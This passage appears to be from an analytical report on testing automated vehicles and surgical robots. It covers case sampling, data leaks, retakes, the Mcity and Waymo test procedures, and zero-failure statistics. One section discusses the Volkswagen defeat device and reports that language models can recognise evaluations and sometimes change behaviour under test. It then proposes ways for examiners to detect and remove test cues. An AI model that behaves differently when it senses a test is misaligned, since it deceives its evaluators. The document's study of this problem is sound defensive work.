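Examiners can choose cases in at least four ways, and a good result means something different for each.

| How the examiner draws cases | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to real frequency | An estimate of the average failure rate in use, with a margin of error | Rare situations, which may not come up at all |
| By hazard level | Competence at a named skill, across easy and difficult versions | How often the system will fail in use |
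| From withheld places or hospitals | Similar performance at other new sites of the same kind | Sites of a different kind |
| By adversarial search | A search of a stated size found no failure | How common the remaining failures are |

Drawing cases in proportion to their real frequency gives the most direct estimate of *R*(*Q*), but it wastes most of the exam on situations that nearly every candidate handles. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of appearing in an exam of 1,000. The average can also hide a cluster of errors in the hardest cases. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied software that checks whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy well enough to start clipping during gallbladder removal. Standard tuning aims to keep wrong approvals at 10% on average. With this tuning, the software wrongly approved eight (21%) of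 39 videos that most of an expert panel had rejected but one expert had accepted. Tuning it to prevent errors in these disputed cases reduced the wrong approvals to two, but the software then approved only 10% of adequate views in time, down from 35%.

An examiner who draws cases by hazard level grades versions of one situation by difficulty. Liu and colleagues do this for a car cutting in front of an automated vehicle by calculating how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. They leave out versions that need almost no response and versions in which a crash is unavoidable, and spread the test cases over the rest. They reason that a vehicle that handles one cut-in will probably handle others at similar distances and speeds, so a modest number of cases can cover the range. They do not use this test to estimate a crash rate, because the mix of cases no longer matches real traffic.

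The assumption that similar cases produce similar results is reasonable for braking, which follows simple physics, but less safe for perception, where a small change in lighting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Grading by braking effort also misses situations that are physically easy but hard to interpret. For example, a car has plenty of time to stop for a flooded road if it recognises the flood.

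When an examiner tests a system in places left out of its training data, the number of places matters more than the number of cases. A thousand operations from one new hospital share the same cameras, the same surgeons and similar patients, so they are weak evidence of how the system will perform at another hospital. Whether to withhold places depends on where the licence will let the system operate. A robotaxi company that will operate only in Phoenix should train on Phoenix streets and be tested there, at times and in traffic that the training data did not include. A test in Boston would measure an ability that its passengers do not need. A surgical robot for sale to any hospital should be tested at several hospitals that contributed nothing to its training data.

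In an adversarial search, the examiner or a computer program keeps changing a case until the system fails. A failure proves that the system has a weakness and often helps the developer fix it. The method is too harsh to use as a pass mark, though, because nearly every learned system fails somewhere. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had been unable to get much above 70% accuracy on a standard benchmark of images altered to fool classifiers. An examiner who uses this method therefore has to limit in advance how strange a case can be and how long the search can last. People should attempt the same cases, because some will be too hard for anyone.

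No single method of choosing test cases can measure everything, so an exam needs to combine several methods and score each part separately. The sum of those scores would not estimate any specific quantity.

### Ordinary conditions or edge cases?

According to Liu and colleagues, many people believe that tests of automated vehicles should focus on edge cases, meaning rare and awkward situations such as a mattress on the freeway. A good argument for this is that developers have already driven millions of ordinary miles, so one more ordinary case adds little, and that learned systems tend to make more mistakes in rare situations. However, as mentioned earlier, over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour.

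Liu and colleagues attribute the 90% figure to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation with about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The article doesn't state that figure. It reports that about 5% of the automated vehicles' crashes took place at work zones or where an earlier incident had disrupted traffic, and it attributes 1.8% to inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%, which may be where the claim comes from.

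The percentage, whatever its exact value, is a share of crashes, not a rate per mile. Ordinary conditions can account for most crashes even when they are much safer, if they also account for most driving. If unusual conditions make up 1% of miles and 10% of crashes, they are 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones. If they make up 10% of miles, they are equally dangerous, and if they make up 20%, they are less than half as dangerous. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not report how many miles the automated vehicles drove in each condition, so readers cannot tell from their data which case is right.

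Another problem is the mix of vehicles, since 1,001 of the 2,100 crashes involved Level 2 systems, which a human supervises. The category of inattention also suits human drivers better than software. Software does not get distracted by a phone, so a low score for inattention does not show that it drove well.

The same data also offer some support for the opposite view. Only 1.3% of the human-driven cars' crashes happened at work zones or earlier incidents, while the share for automated vehicles was nearly four times as high. The difference might reflect a weakness in unusual conditions, or the automated vehicles might just have driven past more roadworks.

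The finding is still a good reason to include many ordinary cases, because a fault that appears in ordinary traffic can injure a lot of people. Neyman allocation, a standard result in survey sampling, helps to decide how many. To estimate an overall failure rate as precisely as possible, the examiner should make each group's share of the exam proportional to its frequency multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. If a system fails in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 10% of unusual ones, and unusual cases make up 1% of its driving, each group produces about half of all failures. The best split of 1,000 test cases is then roughly 910 ordinary and 90 unusual, whereas drawing in proportion to frequency would include only ten unusual ones. The examiner would then reweight the results, as in importance sampling. The calculation requires a rough idea of the failure rates beforehand, which a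 small pilot test could supply.

The dispute also depends on what counts as unusual. A stopped school bus is a routine sight for a human driver, but it is an edge case for a system whose training data contained few examples. An examiner who picks edge cases by asking what people find difficult will miss some situations that machines handle badly.

### Cases that the developer has already used

A realistic test case is of little use if the training data contained a copy of it. This can happen by accident. Successive frames of a surgical video look almost identical, so a researcher who assigns frames to training and testing at random will test the system on near-copies of its training examples. Cosma and colleagues describe a model that scored 0.96 out of 1 at outlining anatomy after such a split, then missed much of the anatomy in images from another source. The remedy is to keep all the images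 from one patient on the same side of the split and, for an exam, all the images from one hospital.

Leaks are harder to rule out for general models, because few of their makers publish the training data. Rau and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general models in their comparison may have been trained on surgical data. An examiner can avoid leaks by recording new cases after the developer has finished training. The National Academies recommend that a separate team, with its own plan for collecting data, test a safety-critical system. An exam body would be such a team, as long as it did not fill its exam with the developer's recordings. It would still need a list of the cities, hospitals and equipment in the training data to tell which of those in its exam were new.

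Developers can also tune a system to the exam without copying any cases. If a road test always uses the same route, a company can drive it thousands of times, map every kerb and adjust the software until each turn is smooth. Human learners rehearse test routes too, but much of what they practise carries over to other roads. The same may not be true of a learned system, so the examiner should check by adding an unannounced route in the same district. If the system does much better on the known route, it has been tuned more to the test than to the district.

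### Retakes

Repeated attempts let a bad system pass by luck. Consider a system that succeeds in 90% of cases, far too few for driving or surgery, and an exam with 50 independent cases and no failures allowed. The system passes with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if its developer can make 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64.

No learner driver takes a test 200 times, but a developer could make that many attempts in a simulator quickly and cheaply.

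Adding cases is a fairly easy way to prevent a system from passing by luck alone. With 101 cases instead of 50, the same system has less than a 0.5% chance of passing even once in 200 attempts. A much better system, with a success rate of 99.9%, would still have about a 90% chance of passing on its first try.

Stopping developers from learning the answers is harder. On a fixed set of 50 cases, the 90% system will fail about five. If the examiner identifies those five and the developer fixes only those, the system will pass next time while still failing about 10% of all other cases.

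Scores can leak information about the test cases even when the cases stay secret. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed this in *The reusable holdout* (2015) using data with random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. An analyst who repeatedly checked features against the held-out set and kept the ones that seemed to work built a classifier that scored over 60% on that set.

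Their solution places a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks how well a classifier does, the program compares its results on the training data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the analyst needs new data. With this method, the worthless classifier scored about 50%, as it should.

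An exam body could apply the same principle by reporting only pass or fail, or a rounded score, and by limiting how often it reports results. The mathematical guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the held-out set, so it does not protect against distribution shift.

In some fields, reuse has done less damage than this experiment might suggest. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark on which researchers had competed for years. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but those that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. A drop that large would still matter a great deal on an exam with a fixed pass mark.

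### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory, where testers ran them on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the engine software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested. The software turned the pollution controls on fully only during tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the fraud by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

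A dishonest developer could do something similar with a driving system. The system could recognize a test track from its satellite position, empty roads or a foam pedestrian. A surgical robot could easily distinguish animal tissue on a bench from a living patient.

A learned system might also come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have reported that large language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning includes the possibility that they are being tested, and experiments suggest that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. This evidence does not show that driving or surgical systems do the same, but a system could do so without understanding what an exam is. If training rewarded careful behaviour on test tracks more than elsewhere, the system could associate that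 behaviour with the look of a test track.

Examiners can measure how recognisable their exam is by training a separate classifier to tell recordings of the exam from recordings of normal service. If the classifier does no better than chance, the candidate probably can't easily recognise the exam either. If it succeeds, the examiners can look for the features it relied on and remove them. They can also compare the exam results with unannounced measurements in normal use, as the West Virginia researchers did.

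### Secret cases, random variation and limits on retakes

Keeping the test cases secret prevents a system from memorising them, but only until the examiner uses them. In a physical driving test, the car's cameras record every case, so the developer has a copy the same day. The cases stay secret longer in a simulator on the examiner's computers, provided the software cannot send recordings to the developer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases are fair or realistic. The examiner can reduce this problem by publishing the rules for generating cases and the proportion of each kind, keeping only the individual cases secret, and releasing them after use.

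Randomly varying the test cases makes recordings of old exams less useful to developers. A pedestrian might step out at a different distance, speed and angle each time, in different clothes and light. But only the features the examiner thought to vary will change, and a developer can use the published rules for generating cases to train on thousands of them. This does no harm if the rules closely resemble real traffic, because the training also prepares the system for the road. Otherwise, the system will improve at the exam but may not improve at driving. Random cases also vary in difficulty, so every candidate should get the same number of cases at each hazard level.

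Limiting retakes works well against passing by luck. With three attempts at the original 50-case exam, the 90% system has about a 1.5% chance of passing, while a 99.9% system is almost certain to pass. The limit has to apply to the developer, not to each version of the software, or a developer could get three more attempts with a trivial update. A limit cannot stop a company from building a replica of the exam and practicing on it in private, so the cases also have to change.

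The examiner should also lock the software being tested before drawing the test cases. Before downloading any test labels, Xiang and colleagues locked their surgical software's models, code and pass thresholds with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. They then evaluated the 300 test videos once. An exam body could require a hash from a developer and check that the software on the road still matches it.

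A developer whose system fails needs to know why, especially if the fault could hurt someone. The examiner should therefore give the developer the failed cases and reuse them only to confirm that the fault is gone. The next attempt would use new cases, with extra ones of the kind the system failed. If a driving system failed at five junctions, for example, a patch for only those five would not be enough to pass.

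## What does a driving test for automated vehicles look like?

The first official driving test for a self-driving car took place in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012. The car was a Toyota Prius running Google's software, and two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sat in the back with a checklist of common situations. Harris reports in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that the car merged smoothly onto a freeway, stopped for pedestrians and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. It stopped at a partly closed road, and a Google engineer had to take over. The car still passed, and three days later Nevada issued it special plates for testing on public roads.

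Google chose the 22 km test route and set limits on the roads and weather. The route had no roundabouts, which Google considered particularly hard. The head of the DMV told his staff that they couldn't fail a car for something its maker said it could not yet do. That rule is reasonable if the licence then keeps the car away from roundabouts. Letting the company choose the route is harder to defend, because the company can avoid situations that it claims the car can handle.

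Singapore has a permanent test for automated vehicles. Every vehicle must first pass Milestone 1, a set of basic manoeuvres on a two-hectare closed circuit that imitates local roads, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a car that encountered a person on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy and another dummy standing in the middle of the road. Milestone 2 adds a document review, simulation, harder manoeuvres and a drive on public roads. Only one vehicle had passed Milestone 2 by the end of March 2022, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Update on LTA's Autonomous Vehicles* (2022).

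A vehicle with at least a year's good record in similar work can now skip Milestone 2. It still takes the basic test, but most of the evidence comes from a long trial on the route where it will operate, with a human on board. To pass, it must cover enough distance there without the human stepping in, according to the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026). This trial samples the deployment distribution directly, but only for one route.

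In the United States, *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) proposed a track test with three parts. Accelerated evaluation would put the car in common crash situations with unusually aggressive drivers around it. Behaviour competence would check up to 50 everyday skills, and corner cases would test known weaknesses, for example by showing a black car at night to a vehicle that relies on cameras. Mcity's researchers and members cut the 50 scenarios to 35 that their track could fit, and to 16 for slow shuttles that follow a fixed path. At a 2021 demonstration, a vehicle narrowly missed a pedestrian, and Peng said that avoiding the crash was not enough for a perfect score (University of Michigan, *First demonstration of Mcity’s test concept for highly automated vehicles*).

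### How the Behavioral Competency Test works

Mcity's Behavioral Competency Test, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, is a detailed procedure for the middle part of that proposal. The examiner does not need access to the car's software.

The examiner starts with a library of driving skills and keeps those the car will need within its operational design domain (ODD). Liu and colleagues chose 14 skills for city streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, in daylight and without rain. These cover crash types that made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. That figure overstates the coverage, since one scenario about following another car cannot represent every way a rear-end crash happens.

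Next, the examiner reduces each skill to a scenario with a few adjustable numbers. In the cut-in scenario, a car in the next lane moves over in front of the test car. The other car holds a constant speed, follows a fixed curve and does not react to the test car. Two numbers then define the case: the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways.

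To find out which combinations occur in real traffic, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded traffic. They then graded each combination by the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. If the test car is closing at a speed of Δ*v* on a car that is a distance *d* ahead, and it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of at least

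*a* = Δ*v*² / (2*d*).

Suppose the test car is travelling at 8.3 metres per second (about 19 mph) and the other car at 3.3, so Δ*v* is 5. The table applies the formula to five distances, with the thresholds Liu and colleagues used for cut-ins.

| Grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Example distance | Braking needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | 50 m | 0.25 |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 | 10 m | 1.25 |
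| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 | 4 m | 3.1 |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 | 2.5 m | 5.0 |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | 1.5 m | 8.3 |

Most of the thresholds come from human drivers. In the recorded cut-ins, about 80% of drivers braked harder than 0.27, 10% harder than 1.96 and 1% harder than 4.41. The last threshold, 7.06, is roughly the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Reaction time matters a lot in the harder cases. A car that took half a second to respond would use up 2.5 m of the distance, making the 4 m case impossible.

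Some skills need a measure other than braking. When an oncoming vehicle drifts into the test car's lane, the test car has to move aside, so the grade depends on how many seconds it has to do so. At junctions, the car can sometimes avoid a collision by speeding up, so the grade considers both braking and speeding up.

The exam excludes trivial and infeasible cases and samples from the other three grades, most densely from the high-risk grade. This produced 36 cases for cut-ins and 783 across all 14 skills.

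The car attempts every case three times. A collision in any attempt fails the case, one failed case fails the skill, and one failed skill fails the exam. The examiner also grades how cautiously the car drove, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative", but this grade does not affect the result.

### How the candidates did

Liu and colleagues gave the full exam in simulation to Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 driving system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, so it failed the exam.

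| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right into the car's path | 72 | 3% |
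| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Vehicle cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| Vehicle alongside drifts into the lane | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light changes | 40 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the collision figures as percentages of cases, but the figures are only possible as percentages of runs. With an oncoming vehicle, for example, the exact figure is 71.24%, which matches 109 of 153 runs but no whole number of the 51 cases.

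The left-turn result shows why repeats are useful. Seven of its 273 runs ended in a collision, and since seven is not a multiple of three, at least one case must have crashed on some of its three attempts but not all. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which the same simulated test gave different results when repeated. Even three attempts can miss a fault. If it causes a crash in one attempt out of ten, three attempts will reveal it only about 27% of the time.

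The software never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit 79% of those who stepped out elsewhere, even though the examiners used the same speed and braking thresholds for both. An examiner who saw a human learner stop for pedestrians at every crosswalk would expect the learner at least to try to stop for a pedestrian anywhere, but that inference would have been badly wrong for this software.

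Liu and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the other failures when they ran the software in continuous simulated traffic. When the software had the right of way, it did not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its path. That would explain many of the collisions with turning and merging vehicles.

Autoware also passed some skills by being very timid. It overreacted to the other car in 81% of cut-in runs. In 93% of crosswalk runs, it waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian was clear. An official exam would need to limit such caution, because under the current rule a car can pass while annoying or endangering the drivers behind it.

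To simplify the simulated tests, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the exact position of every object, so these results don't measure how well it perceives its surroundings. Autoware uses neural networks mainly for perception, so the exam didn't test most of what the system had learned from data.

A simulator can test a system's decisions alone by supplying the correct label for each object. How much such a test misses depends on where failures come from. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated crashes of DiffusionDrive, a neural network that plans a path directly from sensor data. In 95.9% of them, the system had detected the other road user and crashed anyway, which suggests that a test of decisions alone can catch many failures. But it would have hidden the failure that killed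 a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The sensors of an Uber test car detected her six seconds before the impact, as Peng recounts, but the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and decided to brake only 1.3 seconds before hitting her.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 on Mcity's track, using robotic platforms that carried a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla was running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a human driver must supervise. It used its own cameras, and the examiners attached only a satellite positioning receiver. They tested how the car responded to a left-turning vehicle and to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, with five cases for each. The Tesla passed all ten.

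Autoware had crashed in more than half of its runs on both of these skills, but the two results are not directly comparable. The Tesla drove faster, so its cases were different, and it faced only ten, compared with Autoware's 132. Ten clean cases are also far too few to rule out a dangerous failure rate. The track session does show that an outsider can test a commercial car, which is how Liu and colleagues present it.

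Neither candidate represents the leading robotaxis of 2026. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, and the Tesla software dates from 2024. In a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire wrote that they had put a range of commercial systems through the test and found several deficiencies. They did not name the systems or give scores.

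### From 36 cases to a certificate

No examiner can try every combination of distance and speed, so the test needs a way to get from 36 clean cases to a claim about all cut-ins. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass others with similar numbers. Each passed case therefore vouches for a neighbourhood around it. If δ(*c*) is the risk of case *c*, the radius of its neighbourhood is

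γ(*c*) = 1/δ(*c*).

Hard cases thus have small neighbourhoods, which is why the exam needs more of them.

Now take an untested case *c* that lies in the neighbourhoods of several passed cases. Let *p*ᵢ(*c*) be the chance that the car fails at *c*, given only that it passed case *i*. The formula combines the evidence by multiplication:

*p*(*c*) ∝ δ(*c*) × *p*₁(*c*) × *p*₂(*c*) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The confidence after *n* passed cases is 1 minus the average of *p*(*c*) over the whole region that the neighbourhoods cover:

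Conf(*n*) = 1 − ∫ *p*(*c*) *q*(*c*) d*c*

Here *q*(*c*) is a weight that is larger for easier cases. The examiner keeps adding cases until Conf(*n*) exceeds a target, which was 95% in this study.

In a simplified example of the formula that leaves out the risk factor, one nearby pass leaves a 20% chance of failure, and two leave 20% of 20%, or 4%. If 70% of the region (by weight) lies near two passed cases and the rest near only one, the average chance of failure is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%, and the confidence is 91.2%. One more passed case that covered the remaining 30% would lower the chance of failure to 4% across the region and raise the confidence to 96%, enough for a certificate.

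The word "confidence" is misleading here. A statistician's 95% confidence level describes how often a method gives a correct answer. Conf(*n*) is closer to the expected share of situations that the car will handle, so a car with a value of 95% could still crash in one of every twenty demanding cut-ins, which would be terrible driving. Conf(*n*) also doesn't give a crash rate, because its weights do not follow the frequency of cases in real traffic.

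The result also depends on numbers the researchers chose. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure around a passed case to zero, and gave each risk grade a constant that determines the size of its neighbourhoods. Larger neighbourhoods would have produced the same certificate with fewer cases. Multiplying the *p*ᵢ treats each pass as separate evidence, but thirty passes with a blue hatchback are hardly better evidence than one if the car has trouble only with white vans.

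### Do neural networks behave alike in similar cases?

Li, Yang and colleagues used the neighbourhood assumption for cut-ins before this test, in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024), and justified it by experience and intuition. Better evidence comes from researchers who change one feature of a scene in small steps and observe where a learned driver's behaviour changes.

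Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested learned drivers on a simulated road that narrows between two parked cars. They ran each driver three times at each of 12 widths, from a comfortable 3.64 m down to a complete blockage. TFv6 had a clear boundary and stopped in all 12 runs at the four widths too narrow for safe passage. BridgeDrive kept driving at every width and hit the parked cars in all 12 of those runs. Although only TFv6 was safe, the result at one width was a good guide to the result at the next for both drivers.

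This supports the assumption for a single physical measurement, with some blurring. A third driver, HiP-AD, stopped in 11 of its 12 runs at the narrow widths and hit the obstacle in the other. Bulat and colleagues also found that repeating a run with the same random settings did not exactly reproduce it.

When a test varies several measurements, failures can occur at very different combinations of values. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a scenario with three adjustable numbers in which most unsafe runs formed one cluster, but others lay far from it. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) explains that when the measurements interact, testing them one at a time can miss failures. Distance and speed interact in a cut-in, since a small gap is harmless if the cars are moving at the same speed. The Mcity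 test addresses this problem by varying them together.

The assumption is much weaker for features that the examiner does not measure. *Fail2Drive* (2026) placed a mailbox on the centre line of a simulated road, where it did not block the car's path. PlanT 2.0, a learned driver, swerved extensively around it, apparently because a small object in that position resembled the traffic cones at a construction site. PlanT works from a list of objects rather than camera images, so even perfect perception would not have prevented this. Bulat and colleagues report that leading learned drivers' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% across the benchmark's controlled changes to familiar scenes.

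Skills did not carry over well between scenarios either. Bulat and colleagues found that drivers that reliably stopped at a blocked road rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic.

A pass at 10 m is decent evidence about how the car would do at 11 m. The Tesla's five passes with a dummy child are much weaker evidence about a child in a dark coat at dusk, because the neighbourhood in the formula covers only distance and speed. A certificate should therefore list which features the examiner varied and which stayed fixed.

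Examiners can also check the assumption. Li and colleagues first run the cases on stand-in driving models, and treat a case as less representative if the models behave very differently in neighbouring cases. A simpler check, at least in simulation, is to run extra cases halfway between those the candidate passed. If the candidate fails some of them, the neighbourhoods are too large.

### Waymo's own exam

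Waymo's collision avoidance testing also uses a library of short scenarios, but Waymo writes the scenarios, runs them and marks the results itself. The version that Kusano and colleagues describe, for the launch of driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Almost half involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

The company built the library from crash records, videos of human near-crashes, its own driving data and its engineers' knowledge of the system. It started with scenarios from the suburbs of Phoenix, then looked for differences in a dense city. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians, for example, were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so engineers added cases in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. They also added scooter riders who veer from a crosswalk into traffic.

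Waymo's test includes perception, unlike the simulated Mcity test. For most scenarios, staff act out a conflict on a closed track while a car records it with its sensors. New software then drives through that recording in simulation, and engineers can change the other road users' positions or speeds to make the conflict more urgent. If a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well.

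Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check the simulator, which must produce at least as many collisions as the real car. This check covers only the kinds of scenario that are safe to stage with dummies, so it offers less assurance about high-speed conflicts between vehicles.

Waymo also concentrates on scenarios where a crash is neither too easy to avoid nor unavoidable. Its engineers speed up and slow down the reactions of the always-attentive reference driver, and add scenarios to any group whose results don't distinguish the faster version from the slower one. An outside examiner could usefully copy this check, because testing with a group of scenarios that good and bad drivers pass equally often wastes time.

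The pass marks differ more. One collision fails a skill in the Mcity test, while Waymo's software may have collisions as long as it does no worse than the reference driver. Some allowance is necessary in an exam this large, since a system that avoided a collision in 99.9% of cases would still crash in about 13 out of 13,000. But a comparison can be hard to interpret. One software release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous one, because it braked early and hard where the old one had driven past them at close range. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it.

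Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the pass mark, but they do not publish its scores, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed. They do publish a check of the library's coverage. Waymo's test drivers sometimes take over from the software, and the company then simulates what would have happened if they had not. Engineers reviewed 419 such simulated collisions in which another road user had caused the conflict, and found that 106 (25%) had no equivalent in the library. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include.

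If a company with years of driving data missed a quarter of these events, an examiner working from a list of common skills will probably miss more. The examiner could miss fewer by requiring every operator to hand over its simulated collisions and near misses, then using each company's cases to test the others. Cases from a competitor's cars would also be new to the system being tested. Waymo's engineers can use their fixed library to check software changes during development, so its cases may no longer be new to the system by the time of the formal evaluation.

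## How many failure-free trials would show that a system is safe?

A system that sometimes fails can still get through an exam without failing, so the examiner needs to know which failure rates a clean result rules out. Suppose that a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and that each test case is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the examiner finds the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

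(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which rearranges to *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A system with a failure rate above the 95% confidence bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. Unless *n* is very small, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Test | Highest rate not ruled out if nothing goes wrong | Highest rate not ruled out after one failure |
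|---|---|---|
| 8 operations | 31% | 47% |
| 10 driving cases | 26% | 39% |
| 1,000 operations | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 1 million miles | 3 crashes per million miles | 4.7 crashes per million miles |
| 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles |

A robot controlled by machine learning operated on eight pig gallbladders without a failure, and a Tesla passed ten test cases at Mcity. Ten passes without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%. That limit does not apply to ordinary traffic, because Mcity's researchers chose the cases by difficulty. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 0.3% of keyhole gallbladder removals.

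One failure raises the bound by more than half in the longer tests. To rule out a 0.3% injury rate after one injury, a robot needs about 1,580 operations in total instead of 1,000. But an examiner who planned for 1,000 can't just add 580 when an injury occurs, because a robot whose true rate is 0.3% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the stricter procedure that follows from ISO 21448, a vehicle safety standard whose emergency-braking example uses the same zero-failure formula. If the hazardous event occurs during the test drive, the system fails, and the engineers must modify it and start a new test.

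Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. A robot with an injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury.

### How far would a car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. It calculates the distances below at 95% confidence.

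| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, and no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

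A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to show it would rise to 215 billion miles.

The distance increases steeply because a run without deaths is unlikely unless the car is much safer than a human. Over 275 million miles, a car with the human death rate would cause three deaths on average. A car 20% safer would average 2.4 and have only a 9% chance of causing none. The test therefore has to allow some deaths and compare the count with the human one, and either a pass or a fail could be due to chance. The safer car would have an 80% chance of passing with the 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance with 5 billion.

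Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic, because their calculations treated the human rate as known and fixed. But many crashes go unreported, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale. For deaths, that conclusion still holds. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles exceed every injury and crash figure in the table, but the company drove most of them after it began carrying passengers, and it changed the software along the way.

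### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

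Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement does not shorten testing enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this trend and found that the program would reach the required level only after 23 bugs had been removed. The last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a computer makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Driving software makes many decisions a second, so it does not qualify.

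Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further *s* hours is then

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

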